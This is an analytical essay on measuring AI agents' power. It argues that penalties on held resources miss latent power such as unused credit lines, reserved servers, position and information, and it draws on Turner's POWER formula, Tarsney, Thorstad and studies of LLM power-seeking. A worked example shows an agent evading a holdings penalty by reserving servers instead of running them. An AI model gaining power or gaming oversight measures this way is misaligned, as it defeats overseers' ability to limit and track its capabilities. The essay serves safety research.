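# Option value and latent resources: the power that penalties on held resources miss

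## Power, resources and penalties

Power, in the study of artificial agents, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, whether or not the agent uses that ability. Researchers in AI safety worry that capable agents may gather more power than their users intended. A designer can discourage this with a stock-based penalty, a simple method that penalizes an agent in proportion to the resources it holds at a given time. Depending on the measure, these holdings may include money, computing capacity ("compute"), accounts, data or permissions. But an agent's power can increase greatly while its holdings stay the same.

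### Agents, policies and rewards

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) roughly defines an agent as a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and that behaves in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. A large language model, a program trained to produce text, is not much of an agent on its own. It becomes part of one when a developer connects it to tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account. The resulting language-model agent uses these tools to carry out a task over many steps. A user states an objective in ordinary language, the model draws up a plan, software carries it out, and the model revises the plan based on the results. For example, an agent asked to move a company's website to a cheaper host may compare prices, open an account, copy the files and check that the pages load. By the end, it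 has a login and perhaps a stored payment card that it did not have before.

The terms used to describe how such systems are steered come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving scores. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation, or state. A reward is a number attached to a state, and training pushes the policy toward states with high rewards. A penalty is a number that the designer subtracts from the reward. If *R*(*s*) is the reward in state *s* and *h*(*s*) is the quantity of resources the agent holds there, a stock-based penalty replaces the reward with *R*(*s*) − *λh*(*s*), where *λ* is the penalty per unit held. If a task is worth 10 points and the penalty is one point per hundred dollars held, an agent that finishes the task with 200 dollars unspent scores 8. The designer can use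 this score in training, or later to rank the plans that a trained agent proposes.

The best-known argument for wanting agents that do not gather power starts from the claim that an agent with almost any final goal will do better if it stays in operation, has resources, knows more and keeps its options open. Researchers call these aims convergent instrumental goals, and Tarsney observes that many if not all of them are forms of power-seeking. The argument needs two more premises to conclude that catastrophe could follow. The first is that developers can hardly be confident, before they deploy a new agent, that training has removed the tendency to seek power. The second is that an agent with superhuman abilities that valued power would endanger humanity.

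Philosophers dispute the claim that power-seeking is a convergent goal. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but does not think power-seeking is one of them. Thorstad argues that the existing mathematical theorems do not support the fears that people base on them. Tarsney takes a middle position, that the claim about power-seeking has some truth but may predict rather little. This is because one cannot always rank an agent's options by the power they confer without knowing something about its goals. The claim predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

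There is also a simpler, independent reason to penalize held resources. An agent that ends a job with three spare accounts and an administrator's password can do more harm, by mistake or under an attacker's control, than one that ends it with nothing. Some developers have explicitly addressed the larger concern about power. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behavior the company intends its Claude models to have, and is used in training them. According to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026), the document requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity. Such a requirement concerns what people and machines are able to do, so listing a model's accounts would not be enough to determine whether the model had met it.

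### Stocks and options

A stock is what an agent holds now, while an option is something it could do or obtain later. Suppose two agents handle purchasing for two small firms, and each has an account with a balance of zero. The second agent also has a bank credit line of 10,000 dollars that it has never used. A penalty on money held would be zero for both agents.

If a job comes in that needs 4,000 dollars of rented compute by the evening, only the second agent can do it. The same is true of every other purchase under 10,000 dollars. This difference between the agents existed before the job came in and would have existed without it.

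The credit line is a latent resource, which is one the agent does not hold but could obtain or use when needed. When the agent draws on it, the cash balance rises, but the penalty applies only if the designer counts cash. If the designer counts net worth, the holdings remain at zero because the new debt cancels the new cash.

Adding credit lines to the list of counted resources would fix this case if somebody knows that the line exists and can say what it is worth (a line that the bank may cancel tomorrow is worth less than its face value). The list would still miss a password that a colleague would lend the agent if asked, or a free trial that the agent has not yet claimed. Each addition requires a judgment about what the agent could do, and counting holdings was attractive partly because it seemed to make such judgments unnecessary.

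### Power as a disposition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces dispositions as the properties that words like "fragile" and "soluble" pick out. A thing can have such a property while nothing is happening to it, as a glass is fragile while it sits in the cupboard. On the dispositional view, power is a property of this general kind, an ability that exists whether or not anybody exercises it.

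*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money brings power because it is useful for many goals, while a person under physical restraint can pursue very few and so has little power. The paper's formula, POWER, measures this ability by averaging how well an agent could do across many reward functions.

The sociologist Lukes (2005), in *Power: A Radical View*, describes power as a potentiality that may never become actual. The philosopher Anthony Kenny gave an example in *Determinism and Mind*, a lecture on free will. Kenny told the audience that he had not thrown the chalk into the third row thirty seconds earlier. He could have done so, and not throwing it did not take that power away.

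An overseer has a practical reason to care about unused abilities. Lukes, following the political philosopher Peter Morriss, who wrote *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, says that people need to know what others could do, partly to get things done and partly to avoid the risk of unwelcome acts. Brian Barry, another political theorist, suggested that the powerful in any society must include those whom the CIA would want to bribe. The agency would be interested in what these people could do for it, which their past actions would only partly show.

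People have long confused a power with its exercise or with its vehicle, and both confusions stand in the way of this view. Kenny, in *The Origin of the Soul*, illustrates the distinctions with whisky. Whisky has the capacity to intoxicate while it is in the bottle, but it exercises that capacity only after somebody drinks it. The vehicle is the alcohol, the ingredient that gives whisky this capacity, and one can weigh the alcohol but not the capacity. A vehicle need not be an ingredient, since a ring has the power to fit a finger because of its size and shape. According to Kenny, Hume tried to reduce powers to their exercise, and Descartes tried to reduce the powers of bodies to their geometrical properties, which are their vehicles. Morriss brought the discussion of these mistakes into political theory, calling them the exercise fallacy and the vehicle fallacy.

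#### The exercise fallacy

Lukes finds the exercise fallacy among political scientists who equated power with prevailing in decisions. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, recount Barry's distinction between power, the ability to overcome opposition, and luck, the probability of getting what one wants without trying. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get its way more often without being any more powerful. Keith Dowding, whose account Lukes and Haglund criticize, holds that elites may also get what they want through luck while keeping their power in reserve.

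In his lectures, Kenny says he could never remember how to spell "seize" and tossed a coin to decide the order of the vowels, so he sometimes spelled it correctly without having the ability to spell it. In another of his examples, a man stays in a room because he wants to, unaware that somebody has locked the door. Someone watching him could not tell whether he was able to leave.

Logs of a language-model agent's actions record the power it exercised, and so do most behavior tests. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) put leading models in charge of a simulated Linux system and looked for power-seeking, which they define as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. After they corrected for bias with human-labeled data, the rates ran from 0 to about 5 percent per model. Their method detected power-seeking every time they explicitly prompted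 models to seek power, so the low rates are probably not due to an insensitive method. The rates are encouraging about what the models tend to do, but they don't measure how much the models could have done with the access they had. A model with full administrator rights and one with almost none might both score zero.

However, the options available to agents do seem to affect what they do. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested whether agents would break a stated policy when doing so was useful, and found that such violations were rare overall. Making the forbidden shortcut more useful, or indispensable to the task, increased violations more than raising the stakes or mentioning the model's own survival did.

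#### The vehicle fallacy

According to Lukes, sociologists commit the vehicle fallacy when they equate power with wealth and status, and military analysts do so when they equate it with forces and weapons. His counterexamples are Vietnam and postwar Iraq, where the United States had military superiority but found that this was not the same as having power. Stock-based penalties involve the same mistake when they treat an agent's holdings as its power. They can overstate power by counting in full 10,000 dollars in a frozen account, which enables nothing, or understate it by omitting the undrawn credit line, which enables a good deal.

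In *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008), Dowding defends measuring power by counting resources, and argues that the vehicle fallacy is no fallacy if resources are measured relationally. The power of money, for example, depends on how much everybody else has. Menge, in *The role of power in social explanation*, argues that access to resources does not pick out a stable causal capacity, one that works across many cases without depending on peculiar social conditions. The two views are closer than they look, because both make the effect of a resource depend on its surroundings. Dowding thinks a rich enough count can include those surroundings. Perhaps it can, but a penalty based on an account balance does not, because the balance doesn't show what rivals hold or what sellers will accept. Lukes says more modestly that counting resources "can be a clue" to how power is distributed, which seems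 about right for holdings too.

The dispositional view also faces a charge of circularity. Parietti (2015) argues in *On the Concept of Power* that most definitions explain power as what one can do, when "can" just means "has the power to". Formal work avoids this problem by starting from a model of the environment that lists the available actions and their effects. Within such a model, "the agent can reach this state" means that some policy leads there. But somebody has to supply the list, and nobody has a complete one for a language-model agent acting freely on the internet.

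Any measure of latent power also needs some rule for discounting the steps between an agent and what it could obtain. Kenny imagines a job applicant who says he speaks Russian because he is able to learn it. Similarly, an agent that could apply for a credit line is one step further from the money than an agent that already has one.

### Why holdings come first

Holdings are the natural first thing to penalize because they are easy to see, count and check. Bank balances, lists of running servers and tables of user permissions are all kept in records that a program can read at every step. A designer can set a penalty per unit, and an auditor can check the total. Reading a balance requires no theory of the agent's goals and no forecast of what it will do next, whereas measuring an ability requires working out what would happen if the agent tried to use it. Working definitions of power-seeking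 also rely on resources, perhaps for similar reasons. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, counts an action as power-seeking if it aims mainly at more control, influence or surplus resources than short-term survival requires. Surplus resources are the easiest of these to count.

A penalty that counts held resources misses four forms of power. An agent can keep its options open by delaying a step that would rule out others, such as signing a contract, without changing what it holds. It can gain power from its position when other people's work must pass through it, for example if it approves every payment in a firm but owns none of the money. It can gain power from information that makes its existing resources go further, such as which supplier will accept half the listed price. It can also delay accumulation, holding nothing while the penalty applies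 but arranging to acquire a great deal afterward.

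## Power defined as average attainable value

Finding out how much power a penalty on holdings misses requires a measure of power that does not start from holdings. Turner and colleagues built POWER, an average over many goals, from the standard model used in reinforcement learning. Tarsney instead compares what two positions make possible, without assigning either a number. The two approaches agree in the clearest cases, but they differ in others, which matters to anyone who wants a single score for an agent's power.

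### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a model of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. The agent's history affects these probabilities only if the modeler includes it in the state. A reward function, which assigns a reward to every state, represents a goal. Turner and colleagues begin without a reward function because they want to hold the environment fixed and vary the goal.

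The discount rate *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by *γ* to the power *t*. At *γ* = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its full amount, and at *γ* = 0.99 for about 90 percent. The value of a policy from a given state is the expected sum of the agent's discounted rewards. The optimal value is the value of the best policy for that reward function, and it is the state's attainable value for that goal.

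### From attainable value to POWER

Attainable value measures how well placed an agent is to pursue one goal. To measure its ability to pursue many, Turner and colleagues average attainable value over a probability distribution of reward functions. In their simplest case, each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent picks the best policy for each goal before the average is taken. If it had to use one policy for every goal, having options would make no difference in this case, since any policy would get an average reward of 1/2 per step.

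This average has two faults as a measure of power. The first is that it includes the reward of the agent's present state, which the agent cannot change. A state that most goals reward would look powerful even if the agent had to leave it at once. The formula therefore subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward of the present state.

The average also grows without limit as *γ* approaches 1. An agent that can never leave a single state has an average attainable value of 5 at *γ* = 0.9 and 50 at *γ* = 0.99, though it has no more control in the second case. The discount weights of all the steps after the present one add up to *γ*/(1 − *γ*), so multiplying by (1 − *γ*)/*γ* turns the sum into an average per step. The finished formula is:

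POWER(*s*, *γ*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × the average over *R* of [*V*(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*, *R*) is the attainable value of state *s* under reward function *R* at discount rate *γ*. POWER is the reward per step, from the next step onward, that an agent could get on average if it pursued each goal as well as possible. It cannot exceed the expected reward of the best state, and it reaches that maximum if the agent can move to any state in one step and stay there.

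Turner and colleagues also prove that two states have nearly the same POWER if the agent can move back and forth between them in one step. With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 1 − *γ*, or 0.1 at *γ* = 0.9. For a patient agent, a large change in POWER after one step is therefore a sign that the agent cannot return in one step.

### Three states compared

The paper illustrates the formula with three states in a small diagram, which can be pictured as three computers. One is a dead end that runs a single program forever. The "limited" computer can run program A for as long as the agent likes, but can run program B for only one step before returning to A. The "free" computer can run either program for as long as the agent likes. The limited and free computers both start on A. The reward for each program on each computer is again an independent uniform draw.

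At the dead end, the agent gets the same reward at every step whatever it does. The expected value of one draw is 1/2, so POWER is 1/2. On the free computer, the agent compares two rewards and stays with the higher one. The expected value of the higher of two draws is 2/3, so POWER is 2/3.

With the limited computer, the agent's best policy is to run A at every step if A has the higher reward, and to alternate, starting with B, if B does. At every odd step it therefore gets the higher of the two rewards, which averages 2/3, and at every even step it gets A's reward, which averages 1/2. Each even step counts *γ* times as much as the odd step before it, so the average per step is (2/3 + *γ*/2)/(1 + *γ*), or about 0.588 at *γ* = 0.9.

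| Computer | Average attainable value at *γ* = 0.9 | POWER | POWER at *γ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 5.00 | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| Limited | 5.79 | (2/3 + *γ*/2)/(1 + *γ*) | 0.588 |
| Free | 6.50 | 2/3 | 0.667 |

Only the limited computer's POWER depends on the agent's patience, *γ*. As *γ* approaches 0, POWER approaches 2/3, because an agent that cares only about the next step loses nothing by having to leave B afterward. As *γ* approaches 1, POWER falls to 7/12, or about 0.583. The free computer's POWER with *n* programs is *n*/(*n* + 1), so each added program raises it by less. It is 0.75 with three programs and 0.9 with nine.

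The formula has no term for resources. Each agent in the comparison has one computer, so a stock-based penalty on computers would be the same for all of them, even though POWER is a third higher on the free computer than at the dead end. Money, accounts and permissions can affect POWER only by changing which states the agent can reach and how reliably.

### Comparing sets of lotteries

POWER treats a goal as a sum of rewards that the agent collects along the way. Tarsney drops this assumption. In his framework, an agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events, until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy fixes what the agent does at every choice and so produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent's power at a point in the tree depends on the set of lotteries it can produce from there. Its goals are represented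 by utilities, numbers from 0 to 1 that measure how much it values each outcome, and it chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility.

One position gives more power than another if its set of lotteries is larger, and Tarsney defines "larger" in four ways. For each, he asks how a random agent would choose between the two positions. A random agent's utilities come from a distribution that favors no outcome in advance, rules out no pattern of preferences, and assigns zero probability to complete indifference.

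| Relation | When a position has more power than another | What a random agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Its set contains the whole of the other set, and more | More likely than not the greater power |
| Interiority | The other set lies wholly inside its set, away from the edges | The greater power, with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | Its set contains the other set, and more, after a relabeling of outcomes | The greater power at least as often as the lesser |
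| Permuted interiority | The other set lies wholly inside its set after a relabeling | More likely than not the greater power |

If a credit line costs nothing to keep, a purchasing agent that has one can do anything an agent without one can do, by not using it. The set of lotteries available with the line therefore includes the set available without it. Whatever the agent's goal, the best lottery in the smaller set is still available, and for some goals the larger set contains a better one. Free information likewise never shrinks the set.

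Interiority is more demanding, because the larger set has to extend beyond the smaller in every direction. An agent with the larger set can take the best lottery in the smaller one and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and the resulting lottery will still be available to it. Every agent that cares about anything therefore prefers the larger set, and would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and compute may expand an agent's set in this way, but he admits this idealizes them quite a bit.

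The permuted relations allow comparisons between positions that lead to different places. An agent that can travel to Paris or Rome has more power by permuted inclusion than one that can travel only to Oslo. But extra options do not always make a position more attractive. In Tarsney's counterexample, one branch leads to a single lottery that gives three outcomes chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other branch offers a choice between two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns the single lottery into the first of these, so the branch with the choice has more power. Yet an agent will take that branch only if it prefers the second outcome to the first, and a random agent is equally likely to have either preference.

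### Why no single ranking fits every agent

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Most real choices are trade-offs, in which each action closes off something that another leaves open. A single number would rank every pair, but Tarsney proves in Proposition 5 that no complete ranking by power predicts the choices of every kind of random agent, even in the weak sense that agents are at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position.

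The proof compares two positions, called here the veto and the boost. With the veto, the agent rules out one outcome, and the rest are equally likely. With the boost, the agent makes one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With three outcomes, the veto leaves two of them with a probability of 1/2 each, while the boost gives probabilities of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

An easy-to-please agent assigns a utility of 0 to one outcome and 1 to the others. The veto guarantees it a good outcome, for an expected utility of 1, while the boost gives it 4/5. A hard-to-please agent assigns 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the others, so it gets 1/2 from the veto and 3/5 from the boost. Neither kind of agent favors a particular outcome in advance, since the exceptional outcome could be any of the three. A population made up almost entirely of easy-to-please agents will nearly always choose the veto,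 and one made up almost entirely of hard-to-please agents will nearly always choose the boost. Any complete ranking of the two positions, including one that ranks them equal, is therefore wrong about at least one population.

Averaging attainable value has the same problem. If utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average is 0.625 for the veto and 0.6 for the boost, so the veto ranks higher, but hard-to-please agents would still choose the boost. Turner and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their own framework. In one small environment, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. POWER is a mean, so a large gain for a few goals can outweigh a small loss for many.

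Even if an overseer only wants to know what an agent could do, and not what it would choose, the veto and the boost are different abilities, and ranking them requires a reason to weigh one above the other. Suppose one agent can block any payment in a firm and another can speed up any payment. Which has more power depends on whether the goals of concern require a particular payment to go through or only require one to fail. Any single-number proxy makes an assumption of this kind, whether or not its designer states it. Reporting separate scores for several kinds of goals would at least make the assumption visible.

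The assumption matters less when one position includes all the options of another. An agent with the larger set of options does at least as well for every goal, so its average is at least as high under any distribution of goals. The unused credit line is an example. The assumption also matters less for an agent that can bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, because that agent comes close to the best possible result whatever its goal.

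### Which goals the average covers

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution of goals. If every goal in the distribution is to be at the dead end, the dead end has the maximum POWER. They therefore vary the distribution by swapping which states get which rewards. The free computer offers a relabeled copy of everything that the limited one offers, and it also lets the agent stay on B. For any distribution under which the limited computer has more POWER, a swap produces one under which the free computer has more. So across all the versions of a distribution that such swaps can produce, the free computer has more POWER at least as often as the limited one does.

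This reply weights every version equally, though some may be far more likely than others to describe a real agent. The reply also depends on how the modeler divides the world into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among freely but never leave. By the counting argument, most reward functions now favor entering Dreamland. If agents really would enter, the threat that they will resist shutdown is easy to fix. If they would instead regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to their behavior.

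Dreamland is also a problem for a power score. With independent uniform rewards, a Dreamland of 99 states in which the agent can also stay put has a POWER of 0.99, far above the free computer's 2/3. The best reply is to give two states the same reward whenever the difference between them doesn't matter for any goal of interest, which lowers Dreamland's POWER to 1/2, the same as any other dead end. But then somebody has to decide which differences matter, so the score no longer depends only on the structure of the environment.

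### What the agent knows how to do

Because POWER assumes optimal play, it includes whatever some policy would achieve, even if the agent could never find that policy. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where some policy picks the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that the buyer has the power to win. Similarly, some policy types the correct administrator password on the first attempt, even if the agent has no way of knowing it.

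They suggest replacing the optimal policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows. Their example has five final states. An agent that goes left can easily reach either of two. An agent that goes right can easily reach a third, but reaching each of the other two requires one exact action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 at the start. Once it has learned everything except the two rare actions, it can choose among three states, and its POWER is 3/4. With full knowledge, it can choose among all five, and its POWER is 5/6.

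The agent in this example gains power by learning, even though its environment and holdings stay the same. Learning also changes which direction gives it more power. An agent that does not know the rare actions has two states to choose from on the left and only one on the right, while a fully informed agent has three on the right.

The version based on known policies is closer to what an overseer wants to know about a current agent. The optimal version is an upper bound, which is useful if the agent may learn more or if a more capable system may take over its access. Neither is easy to calculate for a language-model agent, because an overseer would have to measure how well the agent pursues each of many goals or obtain a complete model of its environment.

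Having more options can also be a burden. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, notes that a larger menu takes more deliberation and may provoke resentment and competition. Tarsney's definitions can allow for this. If keeping the extra options makes the old outcomes harder to get, inclusion fails because the new set of lotteries does not contain the old one. A Markov decision process can also include the reactions of rivals, but it leaves out the effort of deliberation because finding the optimal policy takes no effort in the model. That burden can appear only in the version based on known policies.

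### From ability to behavior

Much of the criticism concerns what these theorems imply about real systems. Thorstad argues that we can learn little about how an agent will behave from facts about swapped goals, since the agent acts on the goals it actually has. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but it does not follow that the person could easily have become one. Whether an artificial agent could easily have had different goals depends on how it learned them, and the model does not include value learning or training.

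Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls a related weakness designer neutrality. The theorems assume almost nothing about the designers who choose the rewards, but the practical question is what will happen given the choices they make. Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad thinks this claim needs its own argument.

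Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give the best formal reply to part of this criticism. They prove that the tendency to keep options open does not require optimal agents, only a decision procedure that can be redirected by changing its settings. In their simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, the player can die at once or survive to eat a cherry or an apple. Each set of utilities that makes death the best outcome yields two that make a fruit best, one by swapping death's utility with the cherry's and the other by swapping it with the apple's. Even a player that picks an outcome at random survives two times in three.

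Turner and Tadepalli speculate that designers can redirect a trained agent in this sense by choosing a different reward function, and that this will become more true as training methods improve. Thorstad answers that the conjecture goes well beyond what they have proved. Turner and Tadepalli also caution that a trained agent need not pursue the reward that shaped it, which makes it harder to infer the agent's behavior from its reward function.

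The critics seem to be right about prediction, since the theorems do not establish what a trained language model will try to do. This objection is weaker against POWER as a measure of ability, which is what a penalty on power needs. Thorstad points out that an agent might seek power in this sense to benefit humanity or save the whales. A designer can accept that and still want to limit the agent's ability, in case its goals turn out to be worse than expected.

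Gallow raises a different worry, that a definition of power can make its value trivial. If power is the ability to pursue one's own ends without giving anything up, then it is trivially useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his first two results are elementary but still informative, because they imply that agents may give something up or take risks to reach a more powerful position. His relations also don't refer to the agent's own ends, so one can use them to compare two positions without knowing what the agent wants.

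Still, the ability these definitions capture is not quite what people usually mean by power. Gallow finds that an agent with randomly drawn desires tends to choose actions that leave it more choices later. In one of his games, the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes, the chance that it likes the first one best is one in ten, so it will probably wait. But the same tendency can put the agent's survival at risk. Suppose it can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death, and face the same choice again if it survives. An agent with random desires is more likely to play.

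Under independent uniform rewards, POWER also ranks playing above the safe option. The safe option leads to a dead end with a POWER of 1/2. Playing leads to a dead end one time in six, and otherwise to a state with further choices, whose POWER is above 1/2. The formula treats death as one more outcome that a goal might favor, so a designer who cares especially about an agent's ability to keep itself running would have to include that in the distribution of goals.

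## When holdings track power and when they do not

A designer who cannot calculate POWER for a real agent can penalize its holdings instead. This also penalizes power if the two rise and fall together, which is reasonable to expect because resources usually widen what an agent can do. But an agent can gain ability without holding more, and the penalty gives it a reason to do so.

### The penalized objective

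In a single state, the penalized reward is *R*(*s*) − *λh*(*s*). Over a whole task, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of:

the sum over all steps *t* of *γ*ᵗ × [*R*(*sₜ*) − *λh*(*sₜ*)]

Here *sₜ* is the state at step *t*. The penalty applies at every step, so the total depends on how long the agent holds a resource as well as how much it holds. Without discounting, holding 10 units for 20 steps incurs the same penalty as holding 200 units for one. The agent keeps a resource only while it expects the resource to add more reward than the penalty removes, so it should shut down a rented server once it has finished with it. A designer can also set the penalty too high. If a task worth 10 points needs 50 units for five steps, the total penalty at *λ* = 0.05 is 12.5, so the agent scores higher by skipping the task.

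Researchers have also proposed penalizing power directly. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) describes "power aversion" as a research area that aims to give models an incentive to avoid power, or at least to avoid more power than they need. Some models would estimate how much power other agents have, and designers would use the estimates to penalize those agents. Other models would predict, before a task began, what types and amounts of power the task required. Both approaches need an evaluator that can recognize power, and counting holdings is a simpler substitute for one.

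### The tracking condition

Holdings *h* can stand in for power if, among the states the agent can reach, those with larger holdings always have more power and those with equal holdings have equal power. Because the condition covers only reachable states, it may hold in a small training environment and fail once the agent can use the internet.

A penalty on held resources can fail when two states have equal holdings but unequal power, as with the limited and free computers, or the purchasing agents with and without a credit line. The penalty then gives the agent no reason to prefer the weaker state, and an agent with any goal that benefits from the extra ability will prefer the stronger one.

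An agent's holdings can also grow without giving it more power, as when it holds licenses for software that its computers cannot run. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that acquiring resources takes time and may provoke a response from others. Failing to penalize power is more dangerous than penalizing useless holdings, which mostly leads an agent to keep fewer of them or makes it slightly less willing to do its job.

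Even a perfect ranking would not make the penalty proportional to power. Suppose the free computer's agent must hold a license for each program it runs. Its POWER with *n* programs is *n*/(*n* + 1), so the second license adds about 0.167 and the tenth about 0.009, but the penalty is the same for both. An agent that valued each license by the POWER it adds would give up the tenth at a much smaller penalty than the second, so the penalty would have the most effect on the holdings that add the least power.

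The formal results support the claim that more resources tend to bring more power. An overseer who watches holdings needs the converse, that an agent gaining power will come to hold more, which has much less support. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to seek power by accumulating resources, but they don't prove it. Thorstad objects that they suggest this step "without extended argument". The natural way to fill the gap would be to argue that an agent needs resources both to widen its options and to stop humans from closing them off. Thorstad replies, citing Gallow, that disempowering people might itself close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

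Experiments suggest that whether holdings track power depends on the environment. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) trained agents to maximize empowerment, the most information an agent's actions can carry about future states. In Crafter, a survival game, the agents gathered resources and made tools, so a count of holdings would have risen along with their empowerment. In three other environments, they gained empowerment by moving to the center of an arena, or close to a soccer ball or a set of blocks, so a penalty on holdings would have had little or nothing to count.

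### The substitution effect

When the price of one good rises, buyers turn to others that serve the same purpose, which economists call the substitution effect. A stock-based penalty creates a similar incentive because it penalizes held resources but not other sources of the same ability.

Suppose an agent needs to be able to run ten servers at any moment during a task of 20 steps. It can keep them running, which counts as holding 10 units and costs nothing apart from the penalty. Or it can pay a provider 2 points to reserve them, and hold nothing until it needs them. With no penalty, it keeps the servers running. At *λ* = 0.05, the penalty for holding them throughout is 10 × 20 × 0.05 = 10 points, so the agent reserves them instead. Its measured holdings fall from 10 to 0, but it can still run ten servers at any moment. Using them for one step adds a penalty of only 0.5 points.

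| *λ* | Cost of holding | Cost of reserving | What the agent does | Measured holdings | What the ability costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | Holds | 10 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 2 | Holds | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 2 | Either | 10 or 0 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 2 | Reserves | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 | Reserves | 0 | 2 |

These figures leave out discounting, which makes little difference to the result. If the agent pays the fee at the start, the total penalty for holding is still about 9.1 at *γ* = 0.99 and 4.4 at *γ* = 0.9. In general, the agent prefers access on demand when the fee is less than *λ* times the units held times the number of steps.

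The last column of the table stays at 2 points once *λ* passes 0.01, so raising *λ* further does not make the agent lose more by keeping the ability. Suppose the agent values the ability at 6 points. A designer who set *λ* at 0.05, and thought the agent would lose 10 points by keeping the ability, would expect the agent to give it up. Instead, the agent gives up the servers and keeps the ability, losing only 2 points. The penalty removes the ability only from agents that value it at less than 2 points.

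POWER barely changes. Suppose the agent can, with certainty, draw on the servers in one step and hand them back in one step. Then, by Turner and colleagues' result on such reversible moves, holding the servers and not holding them differ in POWER by at most 0.01 at *γ* = 0.99. The penalty for the two states differs by 0.5 at every step.

A provider may fail to deliver, which makes reserving less attractive. Suppose the ability is worth 20 points and the reservation works with probability *p*. Holding the servers gives the agent 20 − 10 = 10 points and reserving them gives it 20*p* − 2, so the agent reserves only if *p* is above 0.6. Reserving servers instead of holding them also has some benefits for the overseer. A provider can refuse a request or keep a record of it, and an attacker who takes over the agent finds no servers already running. These benefits depend on the provider, since an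 arrangement with a stranger on the internet may be harder to supervise than ten servers in the company's own account.

The example also shows why a proxy's good record is weak evidence that it will keep working. A designer might look through past logs and find that agents with larger holdings could nearly always do more. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that such a correlation may not survive once an agent optimizes against the measure, because optimization can lead the agent into situations where the relationship no longer holds. They also prove that if the specified and intended scores never differ by more than *ε* for any available policy, an agent that maximizes the specified score loses at most 2*ε* on the intended one. This condition is demanding because it also covers available policies that are missing from the logs. If the designer meant to penalize the ability by 10, the penalty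 is wrong by 10 for the policy that reserves the servers, even if it is exactly right for every policy in the logs.

### The case for penalizing holdings

The formal case for treating resources as power is still strong. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model a universe divided into regions. At each step the agent allocates its resources among the regions, and each region's share determines which actions the agent can take there. More resources can only add to the agent's available actions, so in this model they never make it worse off.

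They then consider an agent that can take resources from a region it does not care about. If doing so causes no permanent loss and makes possible a plan elsewhere that beats anything the agent could do without those resources, every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. This still holds if the agent cares about the region a little, provided the plan gains more than the agent could lose there. They conclude that most agents will have a strong incentive to gather resources, and will refrain only if their goals strongly discourage it. Utility in the model depends only on the final state of the regions, so holding resources does not reduce it unless a stock-based penalty is added.

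Tarsney's interiority result supports the same conclusion to the extent that a resource helps with every goal. Money comes closer to doing that than most other things an agent might hold.

Some plans require the agent to actually possess resources. In the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, certain actions become available only when the agent allocates the right resources to them. Their example is space travel, which uses up the resources it requires, so a promise of fuel is not enough. In the server example, an agent that must run all ten servers for most of the task gains little from reserving them. The penalty is 2 points for the reservation plus 0.5 for each step of use, compared with 10 for holding the servers throughout. Holding them therefore gives the smaller penalty when the agent needs them for more than 16 of the 20 steps. This makes the penalty hardest to avoid for plans that use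 large amounts of resources continuously, such as running many copies of a model for weeks.

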